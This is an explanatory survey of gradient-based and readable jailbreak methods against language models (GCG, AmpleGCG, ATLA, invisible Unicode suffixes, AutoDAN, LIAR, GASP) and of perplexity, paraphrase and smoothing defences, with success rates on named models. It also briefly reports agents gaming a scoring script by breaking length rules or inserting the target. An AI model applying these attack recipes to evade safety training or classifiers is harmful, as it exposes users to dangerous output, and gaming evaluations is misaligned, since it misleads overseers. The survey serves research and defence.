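Wei and colleagues' prefix injection asks the model to begin with a phrase of agreement. GCG looks for tokens that make such a phrase probable, whether or not they ask for it. The target is an opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $y^\star_1, \dots, y^\star_H$ the tokens of the target, the loss is

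$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \pi(y^\star_t \mid x, s, y^\star_{<t})$$

This is the same expression as the loss in supervised fine-tuning, where developers adjust the weights to make a refusal more probable while the text stays fixed. A GCG attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts part of the text to make agreement more probable.

Zou and colleagues considered a longer and a shorter target. A complete harmful answer would suit only one request, and it would tie the search to one wording when the model might be more likely to produce many others. "Sure" alone would constrain the answer too little, because a suffix instructing the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely. Restating the request in the target keeps the answer on the subject.

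The search does not check whether the model goes on to produce harmful content. It relies on the model continuing as it began. Zou and colleagues describe this as putting the model into a kind of "mode".

### One step of the search

The search starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats four operations:

1. Run the model forward and backward once to get the gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position of the suffix.
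2. At each of the 20 positions, keep the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random, choosing a position and then one of the 256 tokens kept for it.
4. Compute the exact loss of each of the 512 resulting suffixes and adopt the suffix with the lowest loss.

In an example with invented numbers, the target is the harmless "Sure, here is a haiku about rain", and the suffix has three tokens, A, B and C. With this suffix, the target's loss is 4.0, so the model gives the whole target a probability of $e^{-4}$, or about 1.8%. The algorithm keeps two candidates per position, which gives six possible swaps, and draws four of them.

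| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1: A becomes D | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Position 2: B becomes F | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Position 3: C becomes A | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Position 3: C becomes F | 3.3 | 2.9 |

The algorithm changes C to F. The suffix is now A B F, and the target's probability has risen to about 5.5%. In the next step, the algorithm computes a new gradient for this suffix.

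A method that relied on the gradient alone would have changed B to F and made the loss worse. The swap that GCG chose had the least promising estimate of the four, but the gradient was still useful for putting it on the shortlist. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a predicted gradient, which need not be exact because the method still chooses the swap by its true loss.

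To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for several requests, each with its own target. They also add up the gradients, after limiting the size of each so that no single request dominates. The search begins with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which they found better than starting with all of them. The search can also combine losses and gradients from several models. Adding the gradients is straightforward if the models divide text into the same tokens, as the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna do.

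### What the search costs

With 20 positions and 256 candidates for each, there are 5,120 possible swaps per step, and GCG tries 512 of them. For one request, 500 steps take 256,000 evaluations on one model. With two models, the search takes 512,000 evaluations and 1,000 gradient computations, for a total of about 513,000. A search over 25 requests could take up to 25 times as much computation, though it takes less in practice because the search adds requests one at a time.

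GCG tests only a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, suffixes of 20 tokens. Testing every possible replacement of one token in one of these suffixes would take 640,000 evaluations, more than twice as many as GCG performs on one model in a whole run.

It is still slow for anyone who wants a separate suffix for each request. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, report that GCG took 122 hours to attack 100 requests on the small Llama 2 chat model, or about 73 minutes per request. They used 1,000 steps with 256 candidates each. The search also needs white-box access. (Zou and colleagues found that some suffixes also worked on closed models such as GPT-4.)

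### Results on open models

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, with two kinds of task. In the first, the adversarial tokens make up the whole prompt, and the model has to output an exact harmful string, on average 16 tokens long. In the second, the adversarial tokens follow a harmful request, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. They tested every method on the first 100 items of each kind, with 20 adversarial tokens and 500 steps.

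| Method | Vicuna-7B, exact strings | Vicuna-7B, requests | Llama 2, exact strings | Llama 2, requests | Llama 2, one suffix on 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% | 84% |

AutoPrompt did nearly as well as GCG on ordinary requests to Vicuna. This fits the earlier finding that Vicuna had seemed resistant because the optimisers were weak. GCG's advantage is clearest when the model must output a target string word for word, and on Llama 2, which had more safety training.

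In the last column, a single suffix optimised on 25 requests unexpectedly did better on Llama 2 than suffixes optimised on one request each. Liao and Sun saw the same pattern on a set of requests they had chosen partly for difficulty, with 39% for a shared suffix and 1% for individual ones. This may be because a gradient summed over many requests is less noisy.

PEZ and GBDA failed because they work with continuous quantities and convert the result to tokens. GBDA, for instance, optimises a blend of tokens at each position. According to *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), converting the blend to actual tokens loses the precision gained by optimisation, which makes it hard to force a specific opening. Zou and colleagues note that attacks are relatively trivial when the attacker can feed the model arbitrary vectors, but users of a chat service can send only text.

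AutoPrompt and GCG both use real tokens throughout, and both tried 512 swaps per step from shortlists of 256. They differ only in how they choose the position to change, and Zou and colleagues were surprised by how much this mattered. The toy example shows part of the reason. If AutoPrompt had picked position 2 in advance, it could only have tried replacements for B and would have missed the useful swap at position 3. GCG compares positions as well as tokens, so it uses only a few of its trials on a position where nothing helps.

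The settings probably widened the gap. AutoPrompt makes all 512 trials at one position, which has only 256 shortlisted tokens, so some trials must be repeats. If both methods draw at random, AutoPrompt tests about 220 different suffixes per step and GCG about 490. The difference is modest in a single step, but it can build up over the 500 steps of a search because each step starts from the result of the last.

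*SlotGCG* (2026) optimises where the tokens go in the prompt as well as the tokens themselves, instead of always putting them all at the end.

### Why the suffixes are gibberish

GCG's loss depends only on how probable a suffix makes the target, not on how fluent the suffix is. The search therefore does not favor an English phrase over a mixture of code, punctuation and word pieces with the same loss.

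Fluent suffixes are also extremely rare. If about 30 of the 32,000 tokens would continue a text naturally at each position, the share of 20-token suffixes that read naturally throughout is $(30/32{,}000)^{20}$, which is less than one in $10^{60}$. The search doesn't favor fluent text, because it changes one token at a time and chooses each change by its effect on the target. Even if it started from a readable sentence, most of the available swaps would insert a word that doesn't fit. The resulting text has a high perplexity, which makes it fairly easy for a filter to detect.

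Safety training offers little protection against these suffixes. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *AmpleGCG-Plus* that the comparisons used to train reward models cover a wide range of bad answers in natural language but hardly any gibberish. They therefore classify the suffixes as what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation. The target of the search comes directly from Wei and colleagues' other category, competing objectives, so a GCG suffix seems to exploit both weaknesses.

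Calling the suffixes "gibberish" can also overstate how incoherent they are. One of Zou and colleagues' suffixes contained a recognisable instruction to repeat the first sentence and include the word "Sure", which is close to what the search was optimising for. They had the impression that such fragments appeared more often when they optimised over several requests and models. Other suffixes had much less structure. A few readable words don't show that those words make the suffix effective, but they are a reason to doubt that every suffix is pure noise to the model.

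### Training a model to write suffixes

GCG normally returns the suffix with the lowest loss, but Liao and Sun found that this is often the wrong choice. The loss adds up over the target's tokens, so a low loss on later tokens can offset a high loss on the first. For example, a suffix that gives the first of ten target tokens a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.99 has a total loss of about 3.1, while one that gives all ten a probability of 0.7 has a loss of about 3.6. The second suffix gets the first target token, "Sure", 70% of the time, but GCG would return the first suffix, under which the model will usually open with something else, such as "Sorry", and then keep refusing.

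Liao and Sun therefore kept and tried every candidate suffix that GCG had tested. On 30 requests, the success rate on Llama 2 rose from 20% to about 77%. They found an average of more than 12,000 working suffixes for each request they broke, so GCG had been discarding thousands of successful attacks. The comparison favors the new procedure, however, because a request counts as a success if any one of a couple of hundred thousand suffixes works.

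AmpleGCG is a language model, based on Llama 2, that takes a harmful request and writes suffixes for it. It was trained on 318 requests and the suffixes GCG had found for them that worked on both Llama 2 and Vicuna. It produces 200 suffixes for a new request in about four seconds, with no gradient search.

| Method, on 100 new requests to Llama 2 | Suffixes tried per request | Success rate | Time for all 100 |
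|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate search for each request | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| GCG, one shared search | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| The same shared search, keeping the best suffix at intermediate steps | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |

Most of the improvement in success rate comes from trying many suffixes. Doing this with a shared GCG search is enough to reach 94%, and AmpleGCG adds another five percentage points. AmpleGCG improves speed much more, though the six minutes exclude the searches that supplied its training data. Xu and colleagues note that this kind of attack still needs white-box GCG runs for training.

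Kumar and colleagues improved the generator in AmpleGCG-Plus by training it on about 100 times as many suffixes and using a stricter classifier to remove failed ones. They also counted a success only when two judges agreed. With 100 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG succeeded on 81% of requests under this rule and AmpleGCG-Plus on 90%. AmpleGCG had scored 93% with just one of the judges, so the stricter rule lowered its score by 12 points. With 200 suffixes, the success rate on GPT-4 rose from 6% for AmpleGCG to 12% for AmpleGCG-Plus.

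In one experiment, they trained one suffix generator from a pretrained Llama 2 and another from random weights. In an early test, the pretrained one succeeded on 96% of requests and the other on 74%. Knowledge of ordinary language evidently helps a model generate effective suffixes, even though the suffixes aren't ordinary language. The experiment doesn't show which part of that knowledge helps.

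### Changing the loss

Instead of sampling around the problem with the first token, Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, changed the loss. Their method, ATLA, gives each target token a weight that grows with its current loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ATLA}} = \sum_{i} w_i L_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\alpha}}$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on the target's $i$-th token, and $\alpha$ controls how much extra weight goes to the tokens with the highest loss. In the example above, with $\alpha = 1$, the bad first token gets a weight of about 0.69 instead of 0.1, which gives that suffix a weighted loss of about 2.1. For the even suffix, all the weights are 0.1 and the loss is about 0.36. An ordinary average would have given losses of 0.31 and 0.36, so the search would have ranked the suffix that usually fails as the better one.

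In practice, most of the heavily weighted tokens, such as "Sure" and "Step", set the format of an answer. These tokens barely depend on the request, so a suffix found on one request is more likely to work on others. For jailbreaks, Wang and Qi add a term that lowers the probability of the word "I" throughout the answer, because most refusals contain it.

Wang and Qi tested the method on 200 AdvBench requests. On Llama 2, the success rate rose from 66.0% with GCG to 99.5%, and the average number of search steps fell from 534 to 41. On Vicuna, the success rate with GCG was already high, but the average number of search steps fell from 19 to 4. The loss may not explain all of the improvement, since they also used a longer target that ended with the beginning of a first step.

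Some of Wang and Qi's suffixes are visibly related to the answers they produce. One that contained fragments of mathematical typesetting code made Llama 2 write its answer as a theorem with numbered steps, and it worked on 96% of other harmful questions. Wang and Qi selected this example, so its success rate isn't typical. Still, it suggests that a suffix can work partly by getting the model to answer in a format in which it rarely refuses.

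A similar weakness appears when the search covers many requests. In the ordinary average, lowering the loss from 0.5 to 0.1 on a request that the suffix already breaks counts as much as lowering it from 3.0 to 2.6 on one that it doesn't. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, give extra weight to the requests with the highest losses when they choose between suffixes. They also replace a single run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30 steps, then continue the four most promising for 50 steps each, which keeps the total at 500.

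With this scheme, called BOSS, a single suffix optimised on 20 requests succeeded on 78.7% of 200 HarmBench requests to Llama 2, compared with 43.7% for ordinary GCG. Using the new selection rule only for the final choice gave 65.2%, and using it only to pick the four runs gave 55.0%. The swap procedure is the same as in 2023, so much of GCG's remaining weakness seems to lie in which suffixes it keeps.

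### Invisible suffixes

A GCG suffix is obvious to anyone who looks at the prompt. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) built suffixes that a person can't see. They used Unicode variation selectors, 256 characters that change the appearance of the character before them, for example by turning a plain tick into a coloured emoji. The selectors have no visible effect after an ordinary letter, but they survive copying and pasting, and the model receives most of them as three or four tokens each.

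Changing one selector changes several tokens, so the attacker can't adjust single tokens as GCG does. Gao and colleagues used random search instead of gradients. They changed ten neighbouring selectors at a time and kept the change if it made an opening word such as "Sure" more probable. They used successful suffixes as starting points for the requests on which the attack had not yet worked. The search needs the model's output probabilities. The suffixes were 800 selectors long for three of the models and 1,200 for the fourth.

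| Model | Request alone | Random invisible suffix | Optimised invisible suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

These are success rates on 50 AdvBench requests. The random suffixes show that hidden characters alone account for little of the effect, except perhaps on Mistral. The optimised suffixes are no stronger than the best visible ones: I-GCG, a refinement of GCG that uses visible text, had already reached 100% on Llama 2 and Mistral. (In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the same method scored only 29.8% on Llama 2, because it had to find one suffix for many requests.)

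A person reading the screen can no longer notice the attack, because only the plain request is visible, but a program that reads the underlying characters can find hundreds of variation selectors after it. These added characters still count as incoherent text.

### Automated discovery of better optimisers

By 2026, researchers were using AI agents to improve the search algorithm. In the experiments in *Claudini* (2026), agents received more than 30 published attack methods, their results and a script that scored any new method under a fixed computing budget. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly wrote an optimiser, tested it and read the results, but wrote no suffixes by hand.

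One test used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that checks whether messages are safe. The suffix had to make this model skip its reasoning and label a harmful request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as safe. On 40 requests that the agents hadn't used in development, the best existing method succeeded 19 times, and the best methods from two independent agent runs succeeded 30 and 32 times. Getting past a safety classifier is only part of a jailbreak, because the model behind it may still refuse.

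In another experiment, the agents developed optimisers for a harmless task, making small models output ten random tokens. Random targets have no meaning for an optimiser to exploit, so a lower loss should reflect a better optimiser. One agent, GPT-5.5, still found a shortcut by putting the target itself into the starting suffix. The researchers then tested the resulting methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside text override the user's. The best agent-designed method forced the chosen one-word output in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method, even after automatic tuning of its settings.

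Most of the gains came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search had stopped improving. Claude's lowest loss on the random-token task was 2.12 when it started with only GCG and 0.12 when it had the full collection. Late in one run, it also began to game the scoring, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. This lowered the loss in development but didn't help on new requests.

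The discovered methods still need the model's gradients, as GCG does. But the results show that the failure of weak attacks is poor evidence that a model is safe, as ARCA's failure on Vicuna was in 2023. *Claudini* recommends that anyone proposing a defence test it against optimisers that agents have tuned for the purpose.

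## Perplexity filters and the readable attacks built to pass them

GCG suffixes have such high perplexity that a filter can usually recognise them before the model answers. Two papers tested this defence in August and September 2023. In October, two other groups published automatic attacks that get past such filters by producing readable text. Both groups called their method AutoDAN, so the two methods are distinguished by their first authors, Zhu and Liu.

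### Plain and windowed filters

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran GCG on Vicuna with 67 harmful requests and collected 1,407 attack prompts. They used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of these prompts and of about 175,000 ordinary ones, which ranged from chat messages to searches for code. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. The only ones below 200 still ended in the row of exclamation marks that GCG starts with, and these prompts don't work as jailbreaks.

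A plain threshold also stops many harmless prompts. Some of the ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks, especially single words, short phrases, code, mathematics and text in languages other than English. Short prompts can score high because perplexity is an average over tokens, and one unlikely token can dominate the average when there are few. For example, a two-token prompt with token probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.001 has a perplexity of about 3,200.

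A GCG prompt can't be that short, because it contains a whole request and a suffix of 20 tokens. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on the perplexity and length of prompts. On test data it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts and eliminated most of the false alarms. It missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks, whose perplexities were similar to those of ordinary text.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a plain perplexity filter and a windowed one. The plain filter rejects a prompt if its overall perplexity exceeds a threshold. The windowed filter cuts the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and rejects it if any chunk is too improbable.

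Windows help when the suffix is a small part of the prompt. Suppose 80 tokens of ordinary prose have a perplexity of 10 and the 20 tokens of the suffix have a perplexity of 10,000. Perplexity averages logarithms, so the whole prompt comes to

$$10^{(80 \times 1 + 20 \times 4)/100} = 10^{1.6} \approx 40$$

which many ordinary prompts exceed. A window that falls inside the suffix still shows 10,000. An attacker could thus hide a suffix from a plain filter by adding harmless prose, but this wouldn't work against a windowed one. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* goes further and tries to pick out the individual adversarial tokens.

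Jain and colleagues set each threshold at the highest perplexity they found among AdvBench's plain harmful requests, so that the filter responds only to what an attacker adds. On five small open models, at most 1% of GCG prompts passed the plain filter and none passed the windowed one. But the plain filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged an average of 8.9%, including 16% with the Guanaco model.

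These false alarms matter because attacks are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 prompts are attacks, a filter that flags 8.9% of ordinary prompts stops about 890 harmless ones to catch at most 10 attacks. Jain and colleagues considered dropping so many prompts untenable, and suggested passing flagged ones to another defence instead. The filter may need almost no extra computation, because a model already computes the necessary probabilities as it processes a prompt, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

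### Adding fluency to GCG's loss

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for suffixes that are both effective and fluent. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding a perplexity term to GCG's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

The first term is GCG's usual loss, and the second is low when the suffix is probable as text. With $\alpha = 0.1$, nearly all the suffixes passed the plain filter, but most still failed the windowed one. With more weight on fluency, the attack did worse than the request with no suffix.

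They also tried shorter suffixes, which leave less gibberish to detect. These are their results at $\alpha = 0.1$:

| Suffix length | Attack success without a filter | Share passing the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

If success and passing the filter were independent, the ten-token attack would both pass the filter and succeed about 17% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because more fluent suffixes are probably less effective.

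Jain and colleagues claimed only that the filter worked against the optimisers available at the time. Carlini and colleagues had already shown with Vicuna that results from a weak optimiser can be misleading. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary adversarial suffixes from natural prompts, but after the researchers adapted the attack, its prompts had perplexities well below those of natural ones. The target was much easier, though, because the test counted any answer containing the word "purple" as forbidden output.

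### Paraphrasing and random edits

GCG builds a suffix through hundreds of token-by-token choices, so a small change may stop it working. Several defences rely on this brittleness and alter every prompt without trying to detect attacks.

Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the model. A paraphrase keeps the meaning of the request but usually drops the adversarial suffix, because the suffix is meaningless.

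| Model | GCG | GCG after paraphrasing | Harmful request without a suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca answers nearly every harmful request even without the suffix, so the defence had few refusals to restore. The small drop in attack success on Alpaca came from ChatGPT sometimes refusing to paraphrase a harmful request.

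Paraphrasing reduced the quality of the models' answers to ordinary instructions by around 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco on a standard test. ChatGPT sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received that answer as its prompt and generated a reply thanking the user for the information.

An attacker with access to the paraphraser's weights can get round this defence in two stages, first finding a suffix that breaks the target model and then finding a prompt that makes the paraphraser repeat that suffix exactly. Jain and colleagues used GCG for the second stage, and got Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, to return all ten tokens of an adversarial string correctly. Without the weights, this would probably be much harder.

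A milder defence splits the text into tokens differently without changing the text itself. For instance, "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing" instead of one token. At the best setting, this lowered GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but it raised the success of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Refusal evidently depends a little on the request arriving in its usual tokens, which is another small case of mismatched generalisation.

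SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues introduced in October 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. If the model complies on most copies, SmoothLLM returns one of the compliant responses. Otherwise it returns one of the responses that didn't comply. Suppose a suffix fails if any of 20 crucial characters changes, and the defence changes each character with probability 0.1. The suffix survives in a given copy with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The chance that it survives in a majority of ten copies, meaning at least six, is about 0.04%.

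Best-of-N uses random edits for an attack, but it needs only one success. SmoothLLM requires a majority, so a rare success makes no difference.

There is no obvious reason why paraphrasing or random editing would work against a coherent jailbreak, because a paraphrased story is still a story and a role-play prompt with a few typos is still legible. In Shen and colleagues' tests, typos even made one such prompt more effective.

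### AutoDAN (Zhu): writing from left to right

GCG rarely arrives at fluent text because it swaps single tokens in a finished string. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, avoided the problem by building the suffix from left to right, as a language model writes. For each new token, the method goes through these steps:

1. Put a random token at the end of the suffix so far.
2. Score every token in the vocabulary by adding two numbers. One is the gradient's estimate of how much the token would help to produce the target opening, and the other is the log probability of the token after the text so far. Keep the 512 tokens with the highest totals.
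3. Run the model on each of these tokens to replace the estimate with the exact log probability of the target, and add the two numbers again, with a new weight.
4. Draw one token at random, favouring those with high totals, and repeat from step 2 until the same token comes out on top twice. Then fix the token and move on to the next position.

Both scores are necessary in step 2. When the gradient was used alone, the shortlist contained almost no readable tokens, so there was nothing fluent to choose in step 3, and when probability was used alone, hardly any token on the list helped the attack.

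Adding the scores also adjusts the balance between them automatically. After the word "by", many continuations are plausible, so their log probabilities are close together and the attack score can decide between them. After "by inject", nearly the only sensible continuation is "ing". In this example with invented numbers, the three candidates have the same attack scores in both situations:

| Candidate | Attack score | Probability, many plausible continuations | Total | Probability, one plausible continuation | Total |
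|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.04 | −2.7 | 0.001 | −6.4 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.03 | −1.5 | 0.0001 | −7.2 |

In the first situation, C has the highest total because it helps the attack most and is almost as natural as the others. In the second, A has by far the highest total. The method therefore chooses what helps the attack when several options would read naturally, and otherwise chooses what grammar requires.

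Zhu and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 AdvBench requests and tested it on 25 others. Their filter computed the suffix's perplexity with Vicuna-13B and rejected any suffix scoring above 884, a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary user prompts. "GCG with fluency" adds a perplexity term to GCG, much as Jain and colleagues did.

| Model | Attack | Success without filter | Success with filter | Suffix perplexity |
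|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | No suffix | 4% | 4% | – |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 96.4% | 0% | 287,884 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG with fluency | 86.9% | 21.1% | 1,143 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN (Zhu) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 12 |
| Guanaco-7B | No suffix | 28% | 28% | – |
| Guanaco-7B | GCG | 96.0% | 0% | 615,979 |
| Guanaco-7B | GCG with fluency | 87.2% | 69.6% | 287 |
| Guanaco-7B | AutoDAN (Zhu) | 89.3% | 89.3% | 42 |

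The filter made no difference to AutoDAN (Zhu). Its suffixes for Vicuna were more predictable than most user prompts, which had a median perplexity of 126. To bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts. The success rates are probably a little high, since Zhu and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. When they labelled 600 responses by hand, they found that this rule overstated success on Vicuna by about 10%.

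AutoDAN (Zhu) suffixes also transferred better than GCG's when optimised on a single request. On Vicuna, they worked on 77.6% of 25 new requests, compared with 44.0% for GCG. Gibberish may be tuned to the wording of one request and so transfer less well than a readable instruction to answer in a certain way, which applies to many.

The search produced text that resembled jailbreaks people had already found. Some suffixes placed the request in a fictional city or asked for the answer in Korean or as code, which Zhu and colleagues connect with mismatched generalisation. Others gave detailed formatting instructions or asked for quotations from a book that may not exist, which they connect with competing objectives. The scores don't explicitly reward fiction or formats, so the search rediscovered these strategies because they raise the probability of the target. The evidence is a handful of examples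 that Zhu and colleagues chose, which doesn't show how often each strategy appears.

### AutoDAN (Liu): evolving handwritten jailbreaks

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) improves a handwritten DAN-style prompt with a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate prompts, combines the better ones and randomly changes the results. The method needs the probability that the target model gives to a compliant answer, but it doesn't need gradients.

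A language model first rewrites the original prompt in many ways to create the population. Each prompt's fitness is the log probability of the target opening, as in GCG. The search then alternates between two levels.

At the sentence level, the algorithm scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, leaving out common words and names. It averages this with the word's score from the previous round to reduce noise. The highest-scoring words then replace near-synonyms in other prompts, so if prompts with "must" do better than prompts with "should", "must" replaces "should" in more of the prompts.

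At the paragraph level, the algorithm copies the fittest prompts unchanged into the next round. It picks parents for the remaining places at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\text{fitness}}$. Three prompts with fitnesses of −1, −2 and −3 would have chances of about 67%, 24% and 9% of being picked. Pairs of parents may exchange sentences at several points, and a language model rewords some of the offspring. The search stops when the target model's reply no longer contains a standard refusal phrase, or when it runs out of rounds.

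Liu and colleagues produced a separate prompt for each of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. A language model then judged whether the responses answered the requests.

| Target model | Original DAN prompt | GCG | AutoDAN (Liu) | Perplexity, GCG | Perplexity, AutoDAN (Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33.9% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 1,532 | 46 |
| Guanaco-7B | 35.4% | 97.5% | 93.7% | 459 | 39 |
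| Llama 2 7B | 3.5% | 43.1% | 65.6% | 1,028 | 54 |

A perplexity filter left these rates for AutoDAN (Liu) unchanged but reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 2 to zero. The perplexities in the two AutoDAN papers aren't comparable, because Liu and colleagues measured them with GPT-2 and Zhu and colleagues used Vicuna. The success rates aren't directly comparable either, because AutoDAN (Liu) found a new prompt for every request, while AutoDAN (Zhu) searched for one suffix that would work for all of them.

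Much of the improvement on Llama 2 came from the starting prompt and from having a language model do the rewording. A simple genetic algorithm that started from a generic instruction to answer everything succeeded 28% of the time. Starting from DAN raised this to 42%, and adding the language model raised it to 58%. The two-level search added another seven percentage points. AutoDAN (Liu) therefore still depends partly on a prompt written by people, though it makes that prompt much more effective. It is only somewhat faster than GCG, taking about 12 minutes per request on one GPU compared with 15. Liu and colleagues add that the genetic algorithm performs poorly when Llama 2 has a strong system prompt, which it didn't have in these tests.

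### Cheaper and more fluent searches

Later methods were designed to make readable attacks faster, or possible with less access to the target. COLD-Attack and FLRT, both from 2024, need white-box access. COLD-Attack adjusts a continuous version of the text by gradient descent with added noise, then converts the result into words. Its loss can combine success, fluency and other constraints. FLRT searches over actual tokens and penalises repetition as well as perplexity. It optimises the prompt to make the model behave like a copy whose safety training has been undone, rather than to elicit the usual agreeing phrase.

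BEAST uses beam search instead of gradients, extending several candidate texts one token at a time and keeping the best at each step. Its original version stops after a minute.

AdvPrompter trains a language model to write a suffix for each request it receives. Training alternates between searching for good suffixes and fine-tuning the model on them. AmpleGCG is similar, but AdvPrompter's suffixes are readable.

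*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker may not need to train anything. Its method, LIAR, uses GPT-2 to continue the harmful request by up to 30 tokens, sends the result to the target, and tries another continuation if that fails. The text is fluent because it is an ordinary GPT-2 continuation.

Beetham and colleagues derive this method from the mathematics of RLHF. They ask for the suffix writer that maximises a reward for successful attacks, with a penalty for moving away from an ordinary language model $\rho_0$. The best writer has the same form as the best policy in RLHF:

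$$\rho^*(q \mid x) \;\propto\; \rho_0(q \mid x) \times e^{\,R_{\text{unsafe}}(x,q)/\beta}$$

Here $q$ is the suffix, and $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ is high when the target is likely to comply. Sampling many suffixes from $\rho_0$ and keeping the one with the highest reward approximates this writer. The penalty keeps the attacker's suffixes natural, as it does for a chat model's answers in RLHF.

They compared four methods on 104 AdvBench requests, with these averages over six target models:

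| Method | Access | Preparation | Time per suffix | Success, 1 attempt | Success, 100 attempts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | White-box | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 86.4% | – | 94,619 |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | White-box | 1 minute | 14 minutes | 80.9% | – | 117 |
| AdvPrompter | White-box | 22 hours | 0.13 seconds | 46.0% | 87.0% | 29 |
| LIAR | Black-box | 37 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 32.7% | 79.5% | 2 |

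LIAR could write more than 10,000 suffixes in the time GCG takes to find one. Beetham and colleagues therefore compare 100 attempts by the fast methods with one by the slow ones. This comparison is fair if computing time is the attacker's main constraint, but less fair against a commercial service, which can notice a user who sends 100 versions of the same harmful request. Some of LIAR's success at 100 attempts may also come from repetition alone.

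*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) is also black-box, but it does more to learn from the target's answers. A language model with no safety training writes readable suffixes for AdvBench requests, and a second model learns to imitate them. The second model then generates a set of suffixes for a request and represents each one as a vector, so that similar suffixes lie close together. GASP tries one on the target, and another model scores the answer, giving up to two points for each of 21 harmfulness criteria.

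GASP uses the scores to estimate how well each untested suffix would do and how uncertain that estimate is. It then tests a suffix that looks promising or whose estimate is very uncertain. For instance, a suffix close to two failures is a poor choice, but one far from anything tested may be worth testing. This saves queries because the target answers only the selected suffixes. GASP then fine-tunes the suffix writer to make the high-scoring suffixes more likely, and repeats the process.

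Basani and Zhang report that GASP succeeds more often than earlier methods. In their own comparison, they rate GASP's readability as high, that of AdvPrompter and AutoDAN (Liu) as medium, and GCG's as low. They define readability as the probability that the whole prompt is natural language, so a suffix must fit the request as well as read well by itself.

### Translating gibberish into prose

*Deciphering the Chaos* (2024) uses a language model to translate the garbled suffixes that gradient search produces into readable prompts, which work better on other models than the originals do. If a suffix were meaningless to the target model, there would be nothing in it to translate, so the result supports Zou and colleagues' impression that some suffixes contain fragments of instructions. It is also consistent with Wang and Qi's discovery of mathematical typesetting code in one of their suffixes.

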